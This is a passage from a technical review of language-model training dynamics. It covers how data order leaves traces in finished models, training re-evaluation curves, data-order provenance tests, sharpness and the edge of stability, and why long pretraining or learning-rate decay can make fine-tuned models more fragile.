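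In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the experiment with three seeds per setting. They trained each model for 500 steps on an artificial language of brackets, then for 10,000 steps on one of six European languages. In some of the artificial languages the pairs of brackets were always nested, as in ([]), while in others they could cross, as in ([)]. They also compared two tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The smallest models were trained in 24 settings per tokenizer. The table shows how often the three runs agreed on whether the brackets helped.

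| Tokenizer | All three runs gained | Mixed results | All three runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If each run were equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, about 3 of the 24 settings would show three gains and about 3 would show three losses. The Gemma results are close to this. The Llama results are clearly better than chance, and one artificial language, with 128 types of nested bracket, helped in every run for all six languages. English also gained consistently in seven of its eight settings. So some settings probably do benefit, but one run is not enough to detect this reliably.

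The tokenizer might matter because Riazhskykh and colleagues wrote the brackets as numbers, such as 81 for an opening bracket and 209 for the one that closes it. The Gemma tokenizer splits these numbers into separate digits, while the Llama tokenizer doesn't. Such a detail can apparently determine whether the early phase helps.

The measure of the benefit is also sensitive to random variation. It counts how many tokens sooner the pre-pretrained model reached the same loss as a model without pre-pretraining. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to many tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 between models with different starting weights. If the loss is falling by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, a difference of that size would look like a gain or loss of 760 steps, or 7.6% of the natural-language training.

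## What a finished language model retains of the order of its data

The experiments with early corpora and artificial languages varied what kind of data came first. For most of a language model's training, however, developers shuffle the texts, so those in the first tenth of a run are on average no harder or better than those in the last tenth. If the finished model does better on texts from one part of a shuffled run, the cause must be when the model trained on them. Shuffled runs are therefore good for testing whether later updates have more effect on what a model retains of its data.

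Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a small but consistent effect that they call palimpsestic memorisation, after the parchments that scribes scraped clean and reused. Every training text leaves some mark on the model, but later texts partly overwrite earlier ones. They wanted to help a developer who suspects that someone else's product runs on a copy of her model to prove it using the order of her training data.

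### Correlating likelihood with training order

The test has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the developer's training texts and note the step at which her run used each one.
2. Compute the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each text.
3. Rank the texts by step and by likelihood, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated).

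If the suspect model is derived from the developer's training run, it should assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in the run, so the correlation between a text's position in the training order and its probability should be positive.

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the model has no connection with the run. Because the texts were shuffled, calculating it requires no assumptions about what they contain or how the other developer built the model. An unconnected model's likelihoods contain no information about the shuffle, so any other order of the texts would have been equally probable. One can reassign the steps at random 999 times and compute the correlation each time. For an unconnected model, the real correlation is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to thousandth, so it ranks first with a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. In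 practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula for the correlation instead of reshuffling, which lets them compute much smaller p-values.

The guarantee fails if the developer sorted the texts, for example by putting easy ones first. It still holds for a run with several phases if she shuffled the texts within the phase she tests.

### What a reference model adds

Any language model finds a software licence far more likely than a poem, and such differences in predictability are much larger than the effect of when a text appeared in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore take a second model that they know to be independent of the run, subtract its log-likelihood for each text from the suspect model's, and rank the differences. Each difference measures how much better the suspect model predicts a text than expected from the text's difficulty.

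The table shows the effect on a test of Pythia-6.9B-deduped with 20 million tokens of training text. The "deduped" models are a second set of Pythia models, trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The best reference is a model of the same size that trained on nearly the same texts in a different order, because the same texts are hard to predict for both the reference and the tested model. A poor reference makes the test less sensitive but doesn't cause false alarms, since the guarantee against them requires only that the reference be independent of the developer's run.

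### How small the effect is

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. The table restates these values in more familiar terms. Its middle column assumes a bell-shaped relationship between the two rankings, and its last column gives the number of texts needed for a typical test to reach a p-value of 0.001.

| Correlation | Chance that the later of two texts ranks higher | Texts needed |
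|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.3% | about 950 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 95,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.03% | about 9.5 million |

Nobody could tell from a single text when the model saw it. The p-values are so small because the test uses so many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 would give a p-value of about 10⁻²³, though the effect on each text would still be faint.

The method works well as a test of whether one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In three of the exceptions, fine-tuning had damaged the model, raising its loss on the original training text from about 3 to more than 4.5. Six models with no connection to the Pythia runs all gave p-values above 0.1. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. The published weights of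 Pythia-2.8B-deduped match the data order of the ordinary Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and show no match with that of the deduplicated Pile. A researcher who relied on the label to study how particular batches affected that model would therefore examine the wrong batches.

### Order that survives a second pass

The tests most relevant to early updates use data that the model saw long before training ended. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether the order of the first pass over the data was still detectable in final OLMo checkpoints with about seven billion weights. After that pass, the first OLMo model had trained on a further 544 billion tokens, and the later OLMo-1.7 on a further 2,300 billion. The order was detectable in both, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ respectively. These tests needed 64 million and 256 million tokens of text. If each text had 64 tokens, as in their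 other tests, the p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.006 and 0.002.

This is good evidence that a trace of data order can survive a very large amount of later training, but weaker evidence about the first few hundred steps. A first pass is long, and a positive correlation means that the model does *worse* on texts from the beginning of that pass than on texts from its end. The correlation would be positive even if the opening batches had no lasting effect, as long as the later batches of the first pass had one.

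How long the order of the data remains detectable also varies. In one comparison of Pythia checkpoints, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still clearly detectable after another 70,000, with a correlation of about 0.09. The p-values were much lower for Pythia-6.9B than for models with 1.4 billion weights or fewer, so larger models seem to retain more of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained a model with three million weights for ten passes over 50,000 children's stories, reshuffling them before each pass. The order of the last four or five passes was generally detectable, but the order of earlier passes usually wasn't.

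In OLMo-7B, the most recent pass over the data left the clearest trace of its order. In the final Pythia-6.9B-deduped, the first pass left the clearer trace, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷³, compared with 10⁻³⁸ for the second. Pythia's second pass is incomplete and covers only about 44,000 steps, so its first and last texts are fewer steps apart than those of the first pass. The learning rate is also low by then, which makes the updates smaller.

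The order of the training data may be detectable in a model's likelihoods but not in the text it generates. Kuditipudi and colleagues also generated text with Pythia-6.9B-deduped and counted how many eight-token sequences it shared with each training batch. At step 100,000, the model's text overlapped more with recent batches, with a median p-value of 0.0003 from 19 million generated tokens. After 43,000 more steps, the p-value was 0.29, so the test could no longer detect the order of those first 100,000 batches.

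### Training re-evaluation curves

A single correlation can show whether the later texts do better on average, but not whether the last texts do best of all. For that one needs the whole curve. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, go back through the training batches with the finished model and plot its loss on each batch against the step at which the model saw it. If θ_T is the final setting of the weights and B_t the batch from step t, the training re-evaluation curve (TREC) is

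L_re(t) = loss of θ_T on B_t

A re-evaluation curve gives the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order the batches were used. The usual training curve gives the loss on each batch at the time of training, and mostly goes down. If the model retained all its data equally, the re-evaluation curve would be flat. A low point marks a period whose batches the model retained unusually well.

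Bergsma and colleagues measured 600 such curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. The curves typically start high, meaning that the finished model does about as well on the early batches as on text it has never seen. The curve then falls into a valley, and in many runs it rises again before the end. The valley became shallower as the number of tokens per weight increased, so a model trained well past the compute-optimal point retains less of any particular batch.

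The position of the valley depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on the AdamW timescale as a share of the run. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately, and runs with the same timescale had curves of nearly the same shape regardless of which setting had changed. The curve for a model with 3.3 billion weights matched that for one with 111 million, although training the larger model took 1,000 times as much computation. A longer timescale moved the valley earlier. Changing Adam's β values had little effect, even when it removed momentum altogether, which fits the earlier point that the buffers lose information too quickly to preserve a lasting trace.

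### Where the best data should go

The curve would be useful to developers if its valley also marked the best time to train on their most valuable data. To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. They measured each model's loss on new text from the same mixture.

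Under all three schedules, the code mixture helped most in the tenth of the run where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The clearest case was a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. The mixture helped most just before the cut. After the cut, the re-evaluation curve rose even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly, so the fast drop in training loss did not mark the right time to show the model its best data. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the curve was lowest near the end of the run but before the last steps.

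Because the test used new text, the low point predicted where the model would learn most about code in general, not only where it would memorise particular passages. But a simpler rule, putting the best data late but before the learning rate becomes very small, might do as well in these three cases. The curves were also poor at predicting which of two training recipes would work better.

Developers usually put their best data at the very end, but the curves suggest that this can waste it. Bergsma and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers reported that finishing with mathematics problems helped the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so the model received only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero, which is too little to teach it much.

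They also tested their advice on a finished model with 3.9 billion weights, which they trained on another 18 billion tokens. At all three learning rates they tried, placing 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text halfway through this extra training gave a lower loss on mathematical text than placing them at the end. The differences were small, as one would expect when that text made up only 0.14% of all the training data.

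### Predicting the curve before training

A developer can't train a large model twice just to find its valley, so Bergsma and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the curve's shape in advance:

predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

Here t is the fraction of training done, from 0 to 1, and c(t) is the share of the final AdamW weights that comes from an update at that point, scaled so that it doesn't exceed 1. If the formula gives 1, the model has no benefit from having seen the batch. The exponent p made little difference and was fixed at 0.5. The exponent m determines how strongly the formula discounts early batches.

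The discount can move the valley a long way. In the earlier example of a 100,000-step run with linear decay from 0.0003 to 0, the update with the largest share in the final weights came 42% of the way through. With p = 0.5, the formula puts the lowest point of the curve as follows:

| m | Position of the lowest point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 89% |

Even if a schedule makes the middle updates contribute most to the weights, the model can remember later batches better.

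To predict m, Bergsma and colleagues fitted a rule to their smallest models. Under this rule, m is larger when there are more tokens per weight or when the AdamW timescale is shorter. The predicted curves correlated with the real ones at about 0.98, even for models 30 times larger than those used for the fit.

The formula assumes that the model forgets the opening batches almost entirely. With m = 1, a batch seen 1% of the way through the run gets only 1% of the benefit its share in the weights would otherwise suggest. That assumption is less well tested than the fit implies, because a correlation over a whole curve is a weak test of its first 1%, and the curves are averages over windows of about 100 steps. A re-evaluation curve also measures only how training on a batch changed the loss on that same batch. The curve can therefore start at the loss level of unseen text even if better opening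 batches lower the final loss on held-out text, as they did in the Pythia-410M experiment.

### Why early batches lose their effect

The factor t^m needs an explanation, because c(t) already accounts for weight decay and the learning rate. In an appendix, Bergsma and colleagues offer one based on a model with a single weight θ. Each batch has the loss ½h(θ − θ*)², where h is the curvature and θ* is the value of the weight that suits the batch best. One SGD update can then be written as

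θ ← (1 − ηh)θ + ηhθ*

Each update moves the weight part of the way towards θ*, the best value for the current batch. The final weight is therefore an average of all the batches' best values, with a coefficient c for each batch. If those best values stayed fixed, only the coefficients would matter, and the batches with the largest ones would tend to end with the lowest loss.

In a real network, the best value of one weight depends on all the others, and these go on changing. Suppose the best value for a batch is 1 at the end of training, the curvature is 1, and the other batches' contributions cancel out. Without any contribution from the batch itself, its final loss is ½(0 − 1)² = 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.1, the result depends on where the best value was when the update took place:

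- If it was already 1, the update contributes 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.405.
- If it was 0, the update contributes nothing and the loss stays at 0.5.
- If it was −0.5, the update contributes −0.05 and the loss rises to 0.551.

An early batch can lose its effect in two ways. Later updates shrink its contribution to the weights, and what remains may no longer lower the loss on that batch, because it was computed for weights that have since changed. Bergsma and colleagues call the second process minimiser drift.

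The two processes also explain why the lowest point of the re-evaluation curve can come before the end. Drift favours the latest batches, since the weights change little after them. But under a decaying learning rate the last updates are tiny, so their coefficients are close to zero. The lowest point therefore falls between earlier batches whose updates are no longer useful and later ones that barely moved the weights. In the schedule with the sudden cut, the coefficient drops to about a hundredth from one step to the next, and the curve rises there.

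The best evidence for drift comes from two models with 3.9 billion weights, trained with the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had already finished training. The coefficients c(t) were identical, so without drift the two curves should have had the same shape. The curve followed the coefficients closely in the model that was already trained, but only near the end in the one that started from random weights. The effect of a new model's early batches apparently fades because the network is still changing so much, and not just because those batches came first.

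The appendix is less convincing as a derivation of the formula. If a loss is exactly quadratic, the best value for a batch doesn't depend on the current weights, so Bergsma and colleagues have to add the drift as a separate assumption. They set the drift factor proportional to the sum of learning rate times curvature over the remaining steps and say that t^m fits it well. But that sum falls to zero at the end of training, while t^m rises to 1. The sum makes sense as a measure of the drift still to come, and t^m as a measure of how much of the update's usefulness will survive that drift. The theory therefore supports the formula's general shape, but its exact form comes from fitting.

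### Why an earlier study found no effect of order

In *Pythia*, which introduced the models of that name, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They expected models to memorise later texts more often, but found that training order had little effect. They counted a training sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For Pythia-12B, they compared the number of memorised sequences in each batch of 512 with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good, with or without deduplication of the training data.

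The two studies measured different things. Exact repetition is a yes-or-no outcome with a high threshold. If later training lowers the likelihood of texts by a fraction of a percent, the order test can detect the change across a million texts, but hardly any of them will change from memorised to not memorised. Models also tend to memorise passages that occur many times. A standard licence that appears in thousands of documents has no single place in the training order, and removing near-duplicate documents doesn't remove short passages that different documents share.

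The Poisson comparison is also insensitive to a gentle trend, because it pools the counts from all batches regardless of their order. Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per batch rises steadily from 4.5 at the start of the run to 5.5 at the end. The variance of the pooled counts would be 5.08, compared with 5 without the trend, and the difference would be almost impossible to see in a plot. A test that used the position of each memorised sequence in the run would typically detect the same trend with about 2,700 memorised sequences.

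The Pythia result rules out a strong effect of order on exact repetition, such as a model that repeats mostly what it saw in the last tenth of training, but not the small correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues later found in the same family of models. Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't keep a model from memorising a sensitive text by putting it at the beginning or end of training. That conclusion still seems right for ordinary pretraining because the effects are so small, although single texts placed early are somewhat less likely to be retained.

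### Retaining a text and moving towards the final weights

The influence scores of Nishida and colleagues, from August 2026, peaked far earlier in training than one would expect from a test of memory. For an update Δ at weights θ, in a run that ends at θ_T, the reduction in squared distance that they measure is

2Δ · (θ_T − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term raises the score when an update points towards the final weights, and the second lowers it as the update gets larger. If a single weight has a final value of 1, an update of 0.1 scores 0.19 when the weight is at 0. When the weight is at 0.98, the same update overshoots and scores −0.006. Late in training the weights are close to their final values, so even an update in the right direction can have a negative score.

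An update that pushes the weights away from their final position can still make the model better at the text that produced it. Late texts can therefore have slightly higher likelihoods even as a growing share of them produce such updates. The score measures progress along the path of one training run and does not show whether the model remembers the text.

Nishida and colleagues also divided the texts into five equal groups by how hard they were for the finished Pythia-12B to predict. At the beginning and end of training, each group contributed about a fifth of the total score, after all scores were rescaled to be positive. In the middle, the hardest group's share rose to about 25% and the easiest group's fell to about 15%. A text's value in reaching the final weights therefore depends on its timing and content together. The order test and the re-evaluation curve average over content to isolate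 the effect of timing.

### Recency inside the network

These measures all use likelihoods or weights, but the order of training can also appear in a model's activations, the signals inside the network while it processes a text. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on six datasets, one after another, and averaged its activations on test examples for each dataset. Along one direction, the averages lined up in the order of training, with the most recent dataset at one end and data the model had never seen at the other. When the model trained on one of the six datasets again as a seventh stage, the results suggested that a dataset's position depended on the time since the model last saw it, not since it first did.

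The researchers then trained the model for 30 passes on a mixture of data from the different stages. The order of the datasets remained visible, even though this phase did not reward the model for keeping them apart. The distinction may have survived because training did not penalise it either, as with a displacement along a flat direction. This result goes further than the digit experiment with two opposite training orders, because one can read the order from a single model. However, each stage used a separate dataset, which is a much stronger signal than the position of one text in a shuffled run.

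### Fingerprints of the random seed

A finished model may also keep a trace from before its first update. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a language model with random weights is already biased toward some tokens, and which ones depends on the seed. The paper uses these biases as a fingerprint in a method called SeedPrints, which averages a model's outputs over many inputs, finds the tokens or internal dimensions with the highest averages, and tests whether a second model shows the same biases. The paper reports that the fingerprint remains detectable at any later point in training.

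In image-classifier experiments, Das and colleagues found that Adam largely erased the effect of the starting weights' scale on accuracy. They also cite a paper on SeedPrints, by Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), as evidence that language models can retain fingerprints of their seed. Both results can be true, since the image experiments didn't test the effect of the particular random draw, and a preference too weak to affect accuracy may show up in an average over many inputs. In the example run with linear decay from 0.0003, the starting weights still make up 22% of the final weights, so some resemblance is not surprising.

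The seed can also affect what a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on the same data and found that they could tell from the generated text which model had produced it, even when the models differed only in their random seed. Such a fingerprint could come from the starting weights or from the order of the data. The preferences in SeedPrints exist before training begins, so they are a trace of the starting weights and not of the first batches.

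## Whether a trained model is more sensitive to later updates

A finished language model does slightly better on texts from late in its training than on texts from early on. One might conclude that a trained model is more sensitive to updates than an untrained one. That claim can mean three different things:

- Few updates follow a late change, so training has less time to correct it.
- The same change does more damage to a trained model's performance.
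- A trained model learns new material more readily, or less readily.

Each of these needs its own evidence. In the two-valley example, moving the weight by 0.1 from the ridge at w = 0 lowers the loss by 0.005. The same move from the valley floor at w = 1 raises it by about 0.01, so the trained weight is easier to damage. But further training soon repairs the damage at w = 1, while the move at w = 0 determines which valley the run ends in. So a network can become harder to push into another basin, as Kwok and colleagues found, and still lose more performance from each push.

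Repairing a model's earlier abilities also requires the original data. Fine-tuning usually leaves those data out, so any damage it does to those abilities tends to last.

### Rising curvature and the edge of stability

Suppose a finished model's weights move by Δ. Long training leaves the average gradient close to zero, so the loss on the original data rises by about

½ Δ·HΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature along the direction of Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this formula to connect the shape of the loss with forgetting. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if κ is 2 and by 0.1 if κ is 20. If curvature grows during training, the same change therefore does more damage.

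Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found such growth in networks trained with every gradient computed on all the training data. They measured sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. The learning rate η sets a limit on sharpness. On a quadratic loss with positive curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if this factor stays above −1, so h must be below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1 in two directions. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8, and the run converges. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum and further away.

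Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness in real networks kept rising as long as it was below 2/η, apart from brief dips. They call this progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

At ordinary learning rates, sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η. In a small network trained at a rate of 0.01, it reached 200, and the weights began to swing along the steepest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. It then kept falling unevenly while sharpness stayed at or just above 200, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this state the edge of stability.

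They then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. Sharpness started to rise at once and stopped near the new limit of 300. Jastrzębski and colleagues' model of the break-even point had left open whether curvature would increase again after such a cut, and in this setting it does. Most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which may make the finished model sharper than it was before the cut.

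But with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, sharpness typically drops at the very end of training, once the network assigns high probability to its answers. Sharpness also rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why sharpness rises.

Unlike these networks, language models train on small batches, so their sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although high learning rates and small batches keep it lower. They also use Adam-type optimisers, which give each weight its own step size, so the simple limit of 2/η doesn't apply directly. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) acknowledge in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that nobody has definitively shown that language models follow the same dynamics.

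Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how far the predictions moved. Sharpness increased over training in all five. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during that time and jumped when the rate began to fall. This method reflects the average curvature over all directions, which is arguably more relevant to damage from an arbitrary change than the quantity Cohen and colleagues measured.

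### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuned models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining, after fine-tuning each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on general reasoning questions. Its overall results matched those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

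All these checkpoints come from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones also had a lower rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. They then changed the finished models in two ways.

The simpler change was to add random noise to the weights. Noise of a given size did steadily more damage to the model's predictions on web text as the number of pretraining tokens increased. At first the model improved faster than the damage grew, so more pretraining still gave a better noisy model. Past a certain number of tokens, the damage grew faster than the model improved, and more pretraining made the noisy model worse. With larger noise, this happened after fewer tokens.

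The other change was fine-tuning, which gave the same pattern at any fixed learning rate. Fixing the rate is a rough way to apply the same amount of change to every model. In practice, an engineer would choose the best rate for each checkpoint, and a more fragile model might need a lower one. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for the new task, longer pretraining still eventually led to worse predictions on web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets.

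Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo's 7-billion-weight version, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B showed the effect beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per weight. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it. Nobody has shown that it would, so the OLMo-1B result does not establish a general law that more pretraining makes fine-tuned models worse.

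### Why a learned feature creates a weakness

Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining occurs in a two-layer linear network. The target consists of separate features of different strengths. A network that starts with small weights learns these features in order, from strongest to weakest, as in the simulations by Kleinman and colleagues.

Suppose we then add random noise with variance γ² to every weight. A feature of strength σ requires weights of about √σ in both layers, and the weights in each layer multiply the noise in the other. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but it also raises the expected loss from noise by about 2dγ²σ. So the feature is worth learning only if σ is larger than 2dγ².

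With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds back only 1 through noise, but learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 and adds back 0.15. Since the network learns weak features last, extending pretraining eventually makes the noisy network worse.

Suppose a network is fine-tuned on a task that requires a feature at strength 1, while the original task requires it at 0.3. If pretraining learned the feature, fine-tuning moves it to 1, and the error on the original task is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If pretraining never learned it, both layers' weights for that feature are zero. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so the feature stays at zero and the error on the original task is only 0.3² = 0.09. After fine-tuning, the network with less pretraining is better at the original task because it can't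 learn the new one.

In this model, longer pretraining increases both the damage from fine-tuning and the ability to learn from it. This result depends on unlearned features staying at practically zero throughout fine-tuning. In a real network, the weights for these features would be small but not zero, and the network might learn them if fine-tuning ran long enough.

### Token count or a falling learning rate

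Researchers disagree mainly about what makes a trained model fragile. Some attribute it to the number of tokens the model was trained on, while others attribute it mostly to lowering the learning rate, which nearly always happens near the end of training.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied quantisation, which rounds a finished model's weights to a few bits each to save memory. This changes every weight slightly, much like adding noise. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly constant through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered its learning rate after different amounts of training, between 10 and 100 billion tokens. The rounding error after the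 decay was about the same in each case.

This is a serious objection to blaming token count alone, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Watts and colleagues used a similar schedule on models with 60 million weights and found that rounding did more harm after more pretraining. They trained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight, compared with about 625 per weight in the runs by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also saw the error grow in a smaller model with 70 million weights, though more slowly than under a cosine schedule. Token count may therefore matter mainly for small models trained on very many tokens per weight.

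The learning rate falls to zero in all of Springer and colleagues' own runs, but that doesn't settle the question either. A cosine run ten times as long spends ten times as many steps at each low learning rate, so it has more opportunity to sharpen.

The timing of forgetting in fine-tuning again suggests that the learning rate affects a model's sensitivity to later updates. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints with the same settings, and forgetting rose sharply starting with the checkpoints saved just after the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the internal signals more in these later checkpoints. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, since the late checkpoints differ from earlier ones in other ways too.

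In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with about 1 and 8 billion weights under several learning rate schedules, including one that kept the rate constant to the end. They then fine-tuned each model on example answers, trying many learning rates. The table compares the constant schedule's result with the best result from any decaying schedule.

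| Model size | Pretraining loss | Benchmark points before fine-tuning | Benchmark points after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 lower | 0.3 higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 lower | 1.1 higher |

The model that looked worse before fine-tuning did better afterwards. The gain of 0.3 points is about what a different random seed could produce. But Yano and colleagues found the same reversal, with larger gains of 0.8 and 1.1 points, when they added another stage of training before fine-tuning. The benchmarks used after fine-tuning test both instruction following and general knowledge, so a gain could mean that the model forgot less, learned more, or both.

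Watts and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the overtraining paper, separated learning from forgetting more carefully. They fine-tuned each model with many learning rates and compared forgetting between models that had reached the same loss on the new task. By this measure, models trained with AdamW forgot more after longer pretraining. Pretraining with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter decay reduced forgetting, even where it made the pretrained model slightly worse.

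They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours regions where the loss stays low if the weights move. For each update, the program moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. When 60-million-weight models were fine-tuned on code, the loss on web text rose by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pretrained with AdamW. The advantage remained when the two pretrained models had the same loss, so it didn't come only from SAM ending pretraining before the fragile stage. SAM also limited how much the curvature grew along the direction of fine-tuning.

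After a model with a billion weights had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, training it on another 50 billion with SAM instead of the standard optimiser reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%, but didn't help after fine-tuning on music data. The result is still good evidence that long training doesn't have to make a model fragile, because changing the optimiser for a little over 1% of the run removed a good part of the fragility.

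The formula ½‖Δ‖²κ usually overestimated the damage in these experiments, especially after long pretraining or with large fine-tuning steps. It correctly predicts the direction of the effect but does not reliably estimate its size.

### Why the fine-tuning rate matters

Limited capacity could also explain some forgetting, because a model that uses all its weights to predict web text would have to give something up to learn anything else. But in four models with about a billion weights each, Rofin and colleagues found that higher fine-tuning learning rates made models forget more of their general abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. If capacity were the whole explanation, the learning rate shouldn't matter once the model has reached a given loss on the new task.

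They explain this by comparing how far a step moves the model with how much it lowers the loss. On a loss with slope 1 and curvature 1, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, and a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5. The long step goes ten times as far for about five times the improvement. If the curvature is 1.8, the long step lowers the loss by only 0.1, barely more than the short one. Large steps and sharp starting points both make the model move further for the same gain on the new task. The internal signals changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

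A sharper model therefore needs a smaller learning rate during fine-tuning. Whether that solves the problem depends on the task. If the best learning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, Springer and colleagues expect more pretraining to improve both the old abilities and performance on the new task. If it falls slowly, more pretraining may still improve performance on the new task but harm the old abilities.

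### Whether long training makes learning harder

Damage to old abilities is a poor measure of how well a model learns something new. Researchers have often found that networks trained on one task after another become less able to learn new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. Work by Dohare and colleagues is among the best known on this problem. According to Springer and colleagues, most of the evidence comes from small models on small datasets and from reinforcement learning. Proposed causes include high curvature, large weights, units that have stopped responding, and less varied features. Proposed remedies include resetting some weights and adding regularisation.

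In the related warm-starting experiments, a high enough learning rate at the restart could close the gap, so at least some of the apparent loss of plasticity comes from steps that are too small.

Results for language models are mixed. When Springer and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning rate for each checkpoint of their small models, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task for two of the six datasets. When the new task was mathematics or code, it harmed the models' old abilities but not the new ones. With more pretraining, OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions, but the same checkpoints kept scoring higher on questions about images after being trained on that task. Similarly, in Kwok and colleagues' MultiBERT results, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was among the least stable but reached the highest accuracy.

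Rofin and colleagues describe later checkpoints as quicker both to learn new features and to lose old ones, which is nearly the opposite of losing plasticity. Both findings could be right, because pretraining on broad web text prepares a model for most fine-tuning tasks, while a narrow early task may not. No result here shows that a language model generally becomes worse at learning as pretraining goes on.

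### The last texts before fine-tuning

The last part of pretraining might affect a model in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about values and norms, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them.

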